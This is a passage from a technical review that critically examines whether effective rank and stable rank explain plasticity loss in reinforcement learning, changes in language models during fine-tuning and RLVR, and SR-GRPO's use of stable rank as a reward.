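| Shrink and Perturb (the same penalty plus small random changes) | almost none | fewer | lower |
| Dropout | larger | similar | similar |
| Online normalisation | smaller at first, then larger | fewer at first, then more | higher at first, then lower |
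| Adam (a common optimiser) | very large | about 60% early on | large early drop |

Networks trained with Shrink and Perturb kept their plasticity despite having a lower effective rank than ordinary networks that lost theirs. Networks trained with Dropout lost more plasticity than ordinary networks of similar rank. So within one task and architecture, effective rank didn't reliably show which networks could still learn.

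Dohare and colleagues propose continual backpropagation as a remedy. It regularly gives the least useful units new random input weights and sets their output weights to zero, so the replacement doesn't disturb what the network already does. In the 100-class experiment, it replaced about one unit in the last layer every 200 updates. The network lost no plasticity, its rank stayed high and almost none of its units became inactive. But the method improves several properties at once, so its success doesn't show that the high rank was what preserved plasticity.

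### When the correlation disappears

*An Empirical Study of Implicit Regularization in Deep Offline RL* (Gulcehre, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2022) is the strongest challenge to Kumar and colleagues' claim. Gulcehre and colleagues used the same threshold rank but varied the training settings much more widely. With one algorithm, small batches and a few learning rates, agents with higher rank scored better on Atari games. When the researchers added other models and more settings, the correlation disappeared and almost reversed. Some agents with collapsed features matched the best scores from the narrower comparison, and some with high rank played badly.

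The activation function explains part of the difference. In 256 configurations on two games, rank correlated strongly with scores when the networks used ReLU units but not when they used tanh, a smooth function with outputs between −1 and 1. Switching from ReLU to tanh raised rank by about 67, and cutting the learning rate tenfold lowered it by about 54. When networks differ in these settings, the effect on rank can easily hide what a difference in rank would otherwise show.

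Gulcehre and colleagues describe three phases of training for ReLU networks. Rank first falls to a small value while the agent learns simple behaviour, then rises as it learns more complex behaviour, and sometimes collapses along with the agent's scores. The sequence resembles the one in language-model pretraining, but in pretraining the last fall in rank accompanies better performance. A low rank can therefore mean that an agent has barely begun to learn or that it has trained for too long. For these two reasons, rank at a given step was low at both the smallest and the largest learning rates.

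They also tested rank as a way to choose the learning rate without playing the games. They measured regret, which is how far the chosen agent falls short of the best one. After 2 million updates, choosing the agent with the highest rank gave an average regret of 0.24, compared with 0.45 for choosing the one with the fewest inactive units. After 20 million updates, the result reversed, with 0.40 for rank and 0.25 for inactive units. Rank was useful in the middle of training, but relying on it requires knowing which phase the agents are in.

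The results also weaken the case against bootstrapping. Agents that learned to copy recorded actions, without bootstrapping, suffered rank collapse at high learning rates. At the default settings, they kept a much higher rank than DQN but earned lower scores.

### Inactive units and growing weights

If a ReLU unit's input is negative for all the training data, its output is always zero and its incoming weights receive no gradient, so it stops learning. Researchers call such a unit dead, and they call a nearly inactive unit dormant. A dead unit adds only a column of zeros to the activation matrix, so a layer of 512 units with 480 dead ones can't have a rank above 32. Gulcehre and colleagues found a strong correlation between rank and the number of dead units at the end of training. They argue that dead units cause both the final collapse in rank and the poor scores, which would make low rank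 a symptom. The collapse at the start of training needs another explanation, because few units were dead then.

Dead units don't fully explain plasticity loss either. Tanh units can't die the way ReLU units do, and Gulcehre and colleagues saw no rank collapse in their tanh networks on a navigation task. But Dohare and colleagues found severe plasticity loss in tanh networks on their regression problem.

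The number of dead units also depends on which inputs researchers use. *Spectral Collapse Drives Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2025) found that the number fell as a network received more image classes, partly because a larger and more varied set of test images is more likely to activate any given unit. The paper therefore compares the count with that of a reset network on the same classes. Effective rank needs a similar comparison, because more varied inputs can raise it without any change in the network.

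Growing weights are another possible cause. An update of 0.01 changes a weight of 1 by 1 per cent but a weight of 10 by 0.1 per cent, so a network with large weights may adapt more slowly at the same learning rate. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) reports that preventing this decline in the effective learning rate reduces plasticity loss, and that raising the rate again can restore much of the feature learning seen early in training. Penalising large weights slows their growth, but *AltNet* (2025) notes that it sometimes makes rank collapse worse. These two effects could explain why L2 regularisation lowered rank but still helped in Dohare and colleagues' comparison.

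These symptoms don't always occur together. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), a 2023 paper by Lyle and colleagues treats dead units, weight growth and rank collapse as separate mechanisms. *AltNet* says the precise cause of plasticity loss is still unknown.

### Collapsed networks that keep learning

Recent work still finds rank and performance falling together. In *One Model for All Tasks* (2025), effective rank declined as an agent trained on several Atari games at once began to play badly. The most detailed recent test, *Rank Collapse Is Recoverable, Growing |Q| Is Not* (Bu, Peng and colleagues, 2026), separates rank collapse from another problem, value estimates that grow without limit. It covers 612 runs in which simulated robots learned to move. The critic, the network that estimates future reward, had 2,048 units per layer and received 2 to 16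 updates per step of experience. Bu and colleagues stopped a run when the critic's loss or its estimates became extremely large.

In HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, the critics lost much of their effective rank and more than three-quarters of their units became dormant. None of these runs diverged, and at 16 updates per step the agents were still improving after 60,000 steps. When Bu and colleagues periodically reset the critics, the agents did better in all six paired runs. The collapse may therefore still have hurt performance, but resetting changes much more than rank.

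They also tested which measures could predict divergence. In each of two tasks, the runs differed only in their random seed, but some diverged within 80,000 steps and others didn't. The table shows how well measurements from step 15,000 separated the two groups. A value of 1 means that every diverging run scored higher than every run that didn't diverge, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Measure at step 15,000 | Walker2d (31 of 64 diverged) | Ant (11 of 32 diverged) |
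|---|---|---|
| Growth of the value estimates | 0.78 | 0.98 |
| Fall in effective rank from its peak since learning began | 0.79 | 0.94 |
| Share of dormant units | 0.38 | 0.37 |

The fall in rank worked about as well as the growth of the estimates, and much better than dormant units. But training already computes the value estimates, while measuring rank takes more computation and adds little. In a separate set of 24 diverging runs, rank changed noticeably in 14, typically 500 steps after the estimates began to grow. The change in rank may be an effect of the same problem rather than its cause.

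These critics were unusually large and lacked the normalisation that developers usually add. Smaller ones kept their estimates within bounds, though in a shorter test. Divergence is also different from losing plasticity. The experiment shows that rank can help identify critics that are about to diverge, and that a critic can lose much of its rank and still keep learning.

### Does raising rank restore learning?

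If low rank causes plasticity loss, raising rank should help. Kumar and colleagues tried this by adding a penalty to the loss,

$$\mathcal{L}_p(\Phi) = \sigma_{\max}^2(\Phi) - \sigma_{\min}^2(\Phi),$$

which pushes the largest and smallest singular values together. On small sets of recorded Atari play, the penalty improved DQN in all 16 games, by a median of 74.5 per cent, and improved CQL, a method designed for offline learning, in 11 of the 16. When agents played the games themselves, it improved Rainbow by a median of 20.6 per cent but made DQN 11.5 per cent worse. Kumar and colleagues say that it treats only a symptom.

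A network can also reduce the penalty by making its features smaller, without changing their rank. Halving every singular value, for example, cuts the penalty to a quarter and leaves rank unchanged. Since a Q-network's estimates are weighted sums of its features, smaller features may also keep those estimates from growing too large. Offline learning is particularly prone to inflated estimates, because the agent can't try an action and discover that it is worse than expected. The penalty may therefore have helped for a reason that has little to do with rank.

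Lyle and colleagues' remedy, InFeR, adds ten outputs to the network and trains them to stay close to a scaled-up version of their initial values. InFeR tended to raise feature rank and improved Rainbow's average result over 57 Atari games. The gains were largest in games where Rainbow had done badly, especially Montezuma's Revenge, but InFeR slowed learning in some others. Doubling the width of the last hidden layer reduced or removed the slowdown, which suggests that InFeR had left too little room for new features.

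They then tried a simpler way of adding directions, giving the last layer the outputs of a fixed random network alongside the learned features. This should have increased the rank of the layer's input, but scores were about the same as without the extra features. This is probably the closest of these experiments to a test of rank alone, and it suggests that extra directions don't help if the earlier layers learn no better. But random features may be useless for the game even if learned features in the same number of directions would be useful.

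Gulcehre and colleagues used CURL, an extra training objective that makes the features of different game images easier to tell apart, to raise rank. At a high weight, CURL prevented rank from collapsing but made the agents play worse. At moderate weights, it didn't change rank or scores very much. In another experiment, they froze a partly trained agent and kept it playing while a copy learned from its recorded games. With two learning methods that don't choose the best next action when computing targets, the copy's rank rose but its scores fell.

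Continual backpropagation is the most successful of these methods at preserving both rank and learning, but it also adds active units that have small weights. Researchers could separate these effects by adding new units to two copies of a network that has lost plasticity. The new units would each have different random input weights in the first copy, and would all have the same input weights in the second. All would start with output weights of zero, so they wouldn't change either network's output at first. Both copies would gain the same number of active units with small weights, but only the first would gain many new directions. If the first copy learned the next task much faster, that would be good evidence that the number of directions matters.

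Raising a network's effective rank could cause some of the damage it is meant to prevent. *Barriers for Learning in an Evolving World* (2025) tracked effective rank in four kinds of image network over a sequence of 40 tasks and found that it fell as dead and duplicate units appeared. The paper attributes duplicate units to pressure towards lower rank, but names pressure towards higher rank as one possible cause of units that stop learning, because it can drive units into the flat parts of their activation functions, where they receive almost no gradient.

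## What do fine-tuning and reinforcement learning do to a language model's rank?

Language models also have to keep learning after pretraining, when developers train them to follow instructions and solve problems. Li and colleagues measured RankMe during this post-training for Tülu-3.1-8B, which AI2 built from Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. RankMe rose in the first two stages and fell in the third.

| Stage | What the model learns from | RankMe |
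|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) | example responses, which it imitates | rises |
| Direct preference optimisation (DPO) | pairs of responses, one marked as better | rises |
| Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) | its own attempts at problems with checkable answers | falls |

Li and colleagues suggest that the model expands its representations to absorb particular examples and preferences, then compresses them around behaviour that earns reward.

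### DPO as a contrastive loss

For a prompt $x$, DPO gives each response $y$ a score,

$$\hat r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)},$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a fixed reference copy and $\beta$ is a constant. The score is positive if training has made the response more likely. With $y_w$ for the preferred response and $y_l$ for the rejected one, the loss for one pair is

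$$-\log \sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_w) - \hat r(x,y_l)\big) = -\log\frac{e^{\hat r(x,y_w)}}{e^{\hat r(x,y_w)} + e^{\hat r(x,y_l)}},$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. If the scores are 1.5 and −0.5, for example, the fraction is 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. Li and colleagues point out that the right-hand side is a contrastive loss with one negative example. SimCLR, the vision method that pushes different images apart, uses a loss of the same form, and earlier work found that rank rises when networks train on such losses.

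The analogy is correct algebraically, but it doesn't explain much. SimCLR's loss compares embeddings directly, whereas DPO's compares the probabilities of two responses. A model could widen the gap between those probabilities along a single direction without spreading out its activations. SFT also raised RankMe, even though it uses no rejected responses.

### Does longer pretraining make fine-tuning more fragile?

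To see how a higher rank affects behaviour, Li and colleagues fine-tuned checkpoints from different points in OLMo-2-1B's pretraining. They made two versions of each checkpoint. One was trained on Anthropic-HH, a set of about 161,000 conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness, and the other on about 17,700 examples from AlpacaFarm. They then used a language model to judge the two versions' answers to instructions from AlpacaEval, which resemble AlpacaFarm's.

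As pretraining lengthened, the base model's RankMe rose and the win rate of the version fine-tuned on Anthropic-HH fell from 14 to 9 per cent. Li and colleagues conclude that longer pretraining makes a model more sensitive to its fine-tuning data. The losses give this some support. With longer pretraining, the fine-tuned model's loss on Anthropic-HH kept improving, but its loss on AlpacaFarm levelled off or got slightly worse.

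The Anthropic-HH version's win rate could have fallen without that version getting worse, because its opponent changed too. In another comparison, Anthropic-HH versions of late checkpoints won nearly half their contests against the Anthropic-HH version of the final checkpoint, so their quality had apparently levelled off. At least the late part of the fall in win rate therefore probably came from better AlpacaFarm versions.

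Li and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning with five random seeds, which makes their experiment better replicated than the Tülu curves. But it relates win rates to the model's rank before fine-tuning, so it can't show what effect the rise in rank during SFT has.

### More attempts at forty problems

For RLVR, Li and colleagues used pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts at a problem is correct. They generated $N = 512$ responses to each problem, counted the correct ones, $c_i$, and averaged

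$$\text{pass@}k = \mathbb{E}_i\left[1 - \binom{N-c_i}{k}\Big/\binom{N}{k}\right]$$

over the problems. The fraction is the chance that $k$ responses drawn from the 512 are all wrong. If only one response is correct, pass@16 is 3 per cent and pass@256 is 50 per cent. Pass@k with a large $k$ therefore shows how many problems a model can ever solve, and with a small $k$ it depends more on how reliably the model solves them.

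After 2,400 steps of RLVR, the model beat its post-DPO starting point at pass@16 but lost to it at pass@256. Training can easily produce this combination if it makes some problems easier and others harder, as in this example with two problems:

| | Success rate on problem A | Success rate on problem B | Average pass@16 | Average pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5% | 1% | 35% | 96% |
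| After training | 50% | 0% | 50% | 50% |

The test was AMC-23, a set of 40 problems from the American Mathematics Competitions. Each problem counts for 2.5 points of the score, so a few problems can decide which checkpoint looks better at pass@256.

Li and colleagues suggest that a higher effective rank helps a model search for solutions. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) offers an explanation based on overtraining on problems the model can already solve, rather than on rank. If a model solves a problem 2 per cent of the time, its pass@256 on that problem is already above 99 per cent. More training on the problem can hardly raise that figure, but it still concentrates probability on the solutions the model already favours. When the researchers restricted updates to problems with no observed successes, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult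 benchmarks. They also found that ordinary RLVR made some previously unsolvable problems solvable, so a model may still have learned something new even if its overall pass@256 is lower.

### One run per stage

The Tülu curves come from one model family and one run per stage. The stages also came in a fixed order, so RLVR always started from a model whose rank had just risen. Li and colleagues measured changes in rank and behaviour but inferred the connection between them, because they never held rank constant to see whether pass@256 would still fall.

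Repeating a training run can show how much of a change is due to chance. Chen, Le and colleagues (2026) did this with Qwen3-1.7B in *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry*. They measured which pairs of internal features tend to be active together, rather than effective rank. From this they calculated a distance between models, which ranges from 0 (the same strongest pairs) to 1 (none in common). The table includes GRPO, a common RLVR algorithm that compares several answers to the same question.

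| Training | Distance between repeated runs | Distance from the base model |
|---|---|---|
| SFT, 29 steps | 0.034–0.038 | 0.057–0.061 |
| DPO, 29 steps | 0.030–0.033 | 0.032–0.036 |
| GRPO, 100–300 steps | 0.035–0.039 | 0.034–0.039 |

SFT was the only method that moved the model clearly further from its base than repeated runs of the same method were from one another. Chen and colleagues don't claim that GRPO has no effect, because the GRPO runs were short and used slightly different settings, and the comparison would miss any change that all the runs shared. RankMe may also vary less between runs than their measure does. Still, it would take repeated runs to show whether the fall during Tülu's RLVR stage is typical.

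Other studies also found that SFT changes a model's representations more than reinforcement learning does. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) found that SFT created many new features and removed others, while reinforcement learning mostly preserved the existing ones. *Rewriting or Reweighting?* (2026) found that SFT moved structures associated with particular behaviours further from the base model. When reinforcement learning started from an SFT checkpoint, those structures mostly stayed where SFT had left them.

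Post-training hardly changes the spectra of the weights. In *GRRR* (2026), the stable rank of pretrained weights was typically between 109 and 184. For one model, SFT lowered it by only 0.60, and reinforcement learning with GRPO then left it almost unchanged. *GRRR* concludes that post-training mainly redistributes strength across directions. This is compatible with Li and colleagues' results, because changing which directions a weight matrix amplifies can alter the spread of the activations without changing the matrix's singular values.

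### When the model forgets text

SFT doesn't always raise rank. In *LLM Pretraining Shapes a Generalizable Manifold*, Roger, Legate and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-0.6B to forecast time series encoded as tokens. They tracked the model's effective rank on both time series and Wikipedia text, computing it from covariance eigenvalues and averaging over all 28 layers.

| Input | Effective rank before | Effective rank after | Performance |
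|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia text | about 165 | about 25 | perplexity gets worse |
| Time series | about 50 | about 27 | forecasts improve |

Roger and colleagues take the collapse in rank on text as confirmation of catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities during new training. The rise in perplexity shows that the model got worse at text, but the fall in rank alone can't show this, since average rank also fell on time series while forecasts improved. On time series, rank fell in the early and late layers but rose in the middle ones.

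This training was much harsher than ordinary instruction tuning. Its learning rate was 10 to 300 times the one Li and colleagues used to fine-tune OLMo-2-1B. Roger and colleagues also reused the first 1,024 entries in the model's vocabulary for numbers, which probably directly damaged its handling of text. They used one model and list one random seed.

A model that produces bad output may still have the underlying information. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026), fine-tuning quickly stopped models from generating text with certain rules, but they could still interpret those rules in context and use them for prediction. That ability deteriorated only after much longer fine-tuning. Measuring effective rank at both stages could help show whether it tracks the loss of information or only the change in output.

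Kulkarni and colleagues found no link between forgetting and the effective rank of the unembedding matrix before fine-tuning. Roger and colleagues measured a drop in the rank of activations during fine-tuning, so the two results don't conflict.

### Rewarding high-rank reasoning

If low rank limits exploration, rewarding high rank should preserve exploration. Huang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested this with a method called VERL in *Semantic-Space Exploration and Exploitation in RLVR for LLM Reasoning*. They computed effective rank from the singular values of the matrix of a response's hidden states, with one row per token.

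They first found that this rank rose in a Qwen model and fell in a Llama model during ordinary GRPO training on mathematics. When they instead used one row per response, containing the average of its hidden states, rank across the validation set tended to rise. Li and colleagues saw a fall during RLVR, but they used the final token of each text. These results show that reinforcement learning doesn't lower every kind of effective rank.

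VERL rewards both a high rank and a rank that grows during the response. Every 40 tokens, it compares the rank of the response so far with the average of the earlier values. If the first three values are 10, 16 and 20, the differences are 6 and 7, and the growth score is their average, 6.5. Huang and colleagues call rank "exploration" and this growth "exploitation". They found almost no correlation between the two, and conclude that the usual trade-off between exploration and exploitation is largely an artefact of measuring individual tokens. That conclusion depends heavily on their labels, since growing rank could just as well count as exploration.

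The method combines the two measures into a bonus $\Phi$, relative to their recent averages, and adds it to the advantage $A$, which tells the algorithm how strongly to encourage or discourage a response:

$$\hat A = A + \min\big(\max(\Phi, 0),\; |A|/2\big).$$

A wrong answer with an advantage of −1 can therefore end up with −0.5 if its rank is high or growing fast, so training discourages it less. This is an odd incentive, because Huang and colleagues found that wrong answers often had higher rank and faster rank growth than correct ones.

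Even so, VERL improved the average pass@k on five mathematics tests, with $k$ between 16 and 256. PPO is another reinforcement-learning algorithm.

| Model | Before | GRPO | GRPO with VERL | PPO | PPO with VERL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 59.0% | 61.2% | 64.4% | 63.4% | 64.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 76.5% | 74.7% | 78.4% | 74.8% | 77.4% |

Ordinary GRPO lowered Qwen's average score, and VERL raised it above its original level. About 90 per cent of VERL's improvement over GRPO came from the two AIME competitions, where it solved five more of the 60 problems. VERL's largest gain at a single attempt was 21.4 points on a Chinese university entrance exam. That is three questions out of 14, and the model still answered one fewer correctly than before reinforcement learning.

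The results also don't fit a simple link between rank and exploration. Under ordinary GRPO, rank within responses rose for Qwen while average pass@k fell for Qwen2.5-7B, and rank fell for Llama while average pass@k rose for Llama-3.2-3B.

MRPO, the method in *Beyond Alignment* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), gives a correct answer a reward of 1 plus up to 0.5 for effective rank, and a wrong answer nothing. It calculates effective rank from covariance eigenvalues and uses the lowest value in any stretch of 64 tokens, so a long answer can't earn a higher score merely by having more tokens in the calculation.

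In Wang and colleagues' data, higher rank was associated with correct answers in three Qwen3 models, even after adjustment for token-level uncertainty. This is the opposite of what Huang and colleagues found. The two groups used different models and different versions of effective rank, and Wang and colleagues didn't adjust for response length or problem difficulty.

Even a small rank bonus can have a large effect, because GRPO subtracts the average reward for a question and divides by the standard deviation. If four correct answers get rewards of 1.1, 1.2, 1.3 and 1.4, their advantages run from −1.34 to 1.34. The model therefore learns to avoid the correct answers with lower rank, whereas under ordinary GRPO it would learn nothing from these four answers because their rewards would be equal.

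MRPO averaged 49.8 per cent on five mathematics tests, compared with 46.0 for ordinary GRPO, and Wang and colleagues report that it also performs well at large $k$. As with VERL, most of the gain comes from solving five more AIME problems. MRPO begins by fine-tuning the model on 10,000 correct solutions chosen for their unusual hidden states, so the comparison with ordinary GRPO doesn't isolate the effect of the rank reward.

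Neither method directly rewards different answers to the same question. A model could write the same high-rank solution 256 times, and its pass@256 would be no better than its pass@1. *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (2025) instead adapts a bonus from bandit algorithms to favour samples whose hidden states point in directions that earlier samples haven't covered well. This comes closer to rewarding the variety that pass@k depends on, but it doesn't use effective rank.

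A fairer test of VERL would compare it with a version that shuffles the bonuses among the responses in each batch, so that the bonuses are the same sizes but don't depend on each response's rank. For MRPO, researchers could give both models the same initial fine-tuning and add the rank reward to only one. If pass@256 stayed higher with the real rank rewards across several seeds, that would be good evidence that rewarding rank preserves exploration.

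## Can stable rank replace human judgement as a reward?

VERL and MRPO add a rank bonus to a reward based on whether the answer is correct. In *SR-GRPO*, Tang and Yang (2025) use stable rank as the whole reward, without correct answers or human preferences. They argue that hidden states spread over many directions in a good answer but only a few in a poor one. Stable rank picks the better answer more often than chance, but nobody has shown that it remains a good guide after a model has been trained hard to raise it.

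### The algorithm

SR-GRPO repeats four steps:

1. The model in training writes eight answers to a prompt.
2. A frozen copy of the original model reads each answer. Its last-layer hidden states form a matrix with one row per token, and the stable rank of that matrix is the reward.
3. The algorithm standardises the rewards within the group, as ordinary GRPO does.
4. It makes answers with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

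Two different answers almost never have exactly the same stable rank, so every group of answers provides a training signal. Even if all eight answers to a mathematics problem are wrong, SR-GRPO pushes the model towards the ones with the highest stable rank.

Tang and Yang's formula doesn't centre the hidden states, so stable rank partly measures how much the tokens have in common. Suppose every token's hidden state has length 1 and the average cosine similarity over all pairs of tokens, including each token with itself, is $m$. The largest squared singular value is then at least $m$ times the number of tokens, so stable rank can't exceed $1/m$. If the average similarity is 0.5, stable rank is at most 2. To get a high reward, the model has to write text whose tokens have dissimilar hidden states in the frozen copy.

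### Choosing between two answers

The first test uses RewardBench, a set of 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer. *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) introduced the set to test reward models, which are trained on preference data to score answers. Guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time. Choosing the answer with the higher stable rank was right 84.04 per cent of the time with Qwen3-8B, and between 67 and 76 per cent with four other models. These accuracies are unweighted averages over five categories.

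Tang and Yang also compare stable rank with asking the same models to judge the answers, and report much larger advantages on small models. Part of the advantage comes from the scoring. In one baseline, a model sees each pair in both orders and gets credit only if it picks the better answer both times, so random guessing would score 25 per cent. In another, the model gives each answer a mark from 1 to 5. If ties count as errors, random marks would score 40 per cent, close to what three of the small models achieved. A fairer baseline uses the probability that the model says "Yes" when asked whether an answer is good, because ties are then rare. Stable rank beat this baseline on all five models, by 1 to 10 points.

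Stable rank's results on safety are less encouraging. With Llama-3.1-8B, choosing by stable rank gave the right answer in only 43.9 per cent of the safety pairs, worse than guessing. Most of these pairs contain a refusal and a harmful answer, and the rest contain a helpful answer and a needless refusal. Even with Qwen3-8B, accuracy was 76.2 per cent, compared with 92.2 per cent for the best open reward model in Lambert and colleagues' original results. Tang and Yang didn't test whether training on stable rank makes a model more or less safe.

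How the prompt and answer are joined also matters more than the overall scores show. Tang and Yang tried six formats and found that overall accuracy varied by at most 3 points. But from the main results to the format test, Qwen3-0.6B's score rose from 55 per cent to between 81 and 84 per cent on Chat and fell from 71 per cent to between 42 and 49 per cent on Math, changes that nearly cancel in the average.

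A good score on RewardBench may also not carry over to training. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) found that leading reward models scored about 20 points lower on a harder set with new prompts, and that the highest-scoring reward model didn't necessarily produce the best trained model. Many RewardBench pairs come from two models of very different quality, whereas SR-GRPO has to rank eight answers from the same model.

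### Picking one answer from sixteen

Best-of-N selection is closer to what happens in training. A model writes $N$ answers to a question and keeps the one with the highest stable rank. The table shows average accuracy on five science and mathematics tests.

| Model | One answer, most likely tokens | Random choice from 16 | Highest stable rank of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 35.0% | 36.3% | 41.0% |
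| Phi-3.5-mini | 35.7% | 34.7% | 38.7% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 22.0% | 19.8% | 26.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 55.1% | 57.8% | 60.7% |

The gain over a single answer is therefore 3 to 6 percentage points, not the 11.3 points in the paper's abstract. The results are also noisy: choosing at random from 4, 8 or 16 answers should work equally well, but Qwen solved 11, 10 and 16 of the 40 AMC problems in those three conditions. Still, stable rank beat random choice on average for every model and every $N$, and its accuracy rose steadily from $N=4$ to $N=16$. This is probably the best evidence that stable rank carries some information about correctness.

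The case for stable rank would be more convincing with a comparison against other simple rules, such as choosing the shortest answer or the most common final answer. Tang and Yang's example of a low-ranking answer gets stuck repeating the word "Image", which a basic repetition filter would also reject.

### What training achieved

Tang and Yang trained two models with 1.5 billion parameters and compared stable rank with four other rewards: a trained reward model, the model's own scores from 1 to 5 (Self-Reward), the probability it assigns to its own text (perplexity), and the "Yes" probability.

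| Reward | Qwen2.5, STEM | Qwen2.5, mathematics | DeepSeek-R1, STEM | DeepSeek-R1, mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 33.3% | 28.0% | 35.8% | 58.5% |
| Reward model | 31.4% | 27.3% | 35.3% | 62.7% |
| Self-Reward | 31.6% | 30.0% | 34.8% | 61.6% |
| Perplexity | 33.1% | 29.1% | 35.3% | 63.8% |
| "Yes" probability | 32.4% | 26.0% | 37.3% | 61.7% |
| Stable rank | 34.5% | 32.4% | 38.4% | 64.7% |

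Stable rank has the best average in every column. SR-GRPO improves on the untrained Qwen2.5 by 1.2 percentage points on STEM and 4.4 on mathematical reasoning. The abstract gives the improvement as "10% on STEM and 19% on mathematical reasoning", but those figures match SR-GRPO's relative advantage over the model trained with the reward model, which had got worse.

More than half of the 4.4 points comes from the 30 AIME problems, where the score rose from one problem (3.3 per cent) before training to four (13.3 per cent) after. Self-Reward also reached four. The STEM gain comes entirely from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options, because Qwen's score on the other STEM test didn't change. Its GPQA score rose from 19.0 to 21.2 per cent, still below the 25 per cent expected from guessing.

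DeepSeek-R1's largest gain was on OlympiadBench, from 43.6 to 58.5 per cent. Tang and Yang suggest that stable rank rewards structured reasoning, but the other four rewards also raised the score, to between 55.0 and 57.2 per cent. Most of the improvement doesn't need training, since the model scored between 51.9 and 55.1 per cent before this training when it sampled its answers instead of always taking the most likely token.

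The reward model may also have been a weak baseline. Malik and colleagues found that training can go much worse when the reward model and the model being trained come from different lineages. Tang and Yang used a reward model built on Qwen3 to train models built on earlier Qwen versions, but they always computed stable rank with a copy of the model being trained.

On WildBench, which tests open-ended conversation, stable rank raised the two models' ratings by 26 and 19 points, more than any other reward did. On the usual Elo scale, models with those gains would win about 54 and 53 per cent of contests against their untrained versions. GPT-4o mini judged the answers, so this is only indirect evidence about what people would prefer.

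Each result comes from one training run, and there is no control with random rewards. Such a control matters because training can change a model's accuracy even when the reward carries no information. *Unrewarded Exploration in Large Language Models Reveals Latent Learning from Psychology* (2026) claims that, under the assumptions of its theorem, GRPO can improve a model even without a reward signal.

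### Does length explain the accuracy?

Stable rank tends to be higher for shorter answers (its rank correlation with the number of tokens is −0.29). That could help it on RewardBench, where length often indicates which answer is better. *Foundational Autoraters* (2024), a study of language models trained as judges, counted how often the better answer was the longer one. The table compares rules based on those counts, ignoring ties, with two spectral measures computed on Qwen3-8B.

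| Category | Pick the longer | Pick the shorter | Effective rank | Stable rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 79.1% | 20.9% | 87.7% | 87.2% |
| Chat Hard | 29.6% | 70.4% | 59.5% | 84.0% |
| Safety | 41.9% | 58.1% | 36.4% | 76.2% |
| Code | 35.7% | 64.3% | 76.1% | 88.4% |
| Math | 6.5% | 93.5% | 12.8% | 84.3% |
| Average | 38.6% | 61.4% | 54.5% | 84.0% |

A bias towards short answers can't fully explain stable rank's accuracy. In Chat, the better answer was shorter in only about 21 per cent of pairs, so stable rank must have correctly picked the longer answer in at least 66 per cent of pairs. In Code, where the worse answer contains a bug, it was 24 percentage points more accurate than always picking the shorter answer.

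Length is a much bigger problem for Math, where picking the shorter answer beats stable rank on all five models. The better answers are human reference solutions and the worse ones are faulty solutions by language models, so a scorer could also do well by recognising human writing without checking any mathematics.

Picking the longer answer in Chat and the shorter one in every other category would average about 73 per cent, which beats stable rank on three of the five models. The comparison is a little unfair, because stable rank isn't told the category, but it shows that scoring 67 or 71 per cent on this benchmark is weak evidence of being able to judge quality. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (2024) found that penalising length noticeably improved the RewardBench scores of trained reward models.

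Tang and Yang used neither of two existing checks that would separate length from quality more directly. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) reports accuracy separately for pairs where the better answer is longer and pairs where it is shorter. *reWordBench* (2025) limits one comparison to answers whose lengths differ by at most three tokens.

The effective rank results also weaken the paper's theoretical argument. The paper cites the softmax bottleneck and the harm done by collapsed representations, but both arguments apply to effective rank at least as well as to stable rank. Yet effective rank was barely better than guessing overall. On Math it was wrong 87 per cent of the time, so choosing the answer with the lower effective rank would have beaten stable rank. Length probably explains this, because a longer answer has room for more directions. Rewarding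 correct answers does not always raise rank either. In *SLPO* (2026), which trains models to reason in hidden vectors, effective rank fell in every combination of model, dataset and training method.

### Coherence, repetition and connecting words

Tang and Yang correlated stable rank with 37 properties of the RewardBench answers and concluded that it favours coherent, dense text with well-placed reasoning words. Length could explain most of the evidence for coherence and density. The number of sentences has the strongest correlation (−0.37), followed by the variation in similarity between neighbouring sentences (−0.36), which they treat as a sign of incoherence. But an answer with two sentences has only one pair of neighbours, so its variation is zero however badly the sentences fit together.

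Vocabulary has the same problem, because common words recur and the share of different words in a text normally falls as the text gets longer. The correlation between this share and stable rank is 0.24, but only 0.14 after correcting for length. The most direct measure of repetition, the share of ten-token passages that occur more than once, has a rank correlation of just −0.11 with stable rank.

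The evidence about reasoning words is weaker still. Answers with higher stable rank generally used fewer connecting words. For words such as "however" and "but", the ordinary correlation with stable rank was 0.19, but the rank correlation was only 0.07. For "because" and "therefore", the rank correlation was zero. Tang and Yang infer that a few well-placed connecting words help and that more don't. A few extreme pairs could also produce the gap between the ordinary and rank correlations, since a single "but" in a ten-token answer counts as ten per hundred tokens. Their method also counts words inside other words, such as "but" in "attribute" and "if" in "different", and a third of the pairs are computer code, where "if" is a command.

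### What a frozen scorer prevents

If SR-GRPO measured stable rank on the model being trained, the model could raise its reward by rescaling its last-layer activations and the weights applied to them, without changing any answer. Tang and Yang prevent this by scoring with the frozen copy, which always gives the same text the same score.

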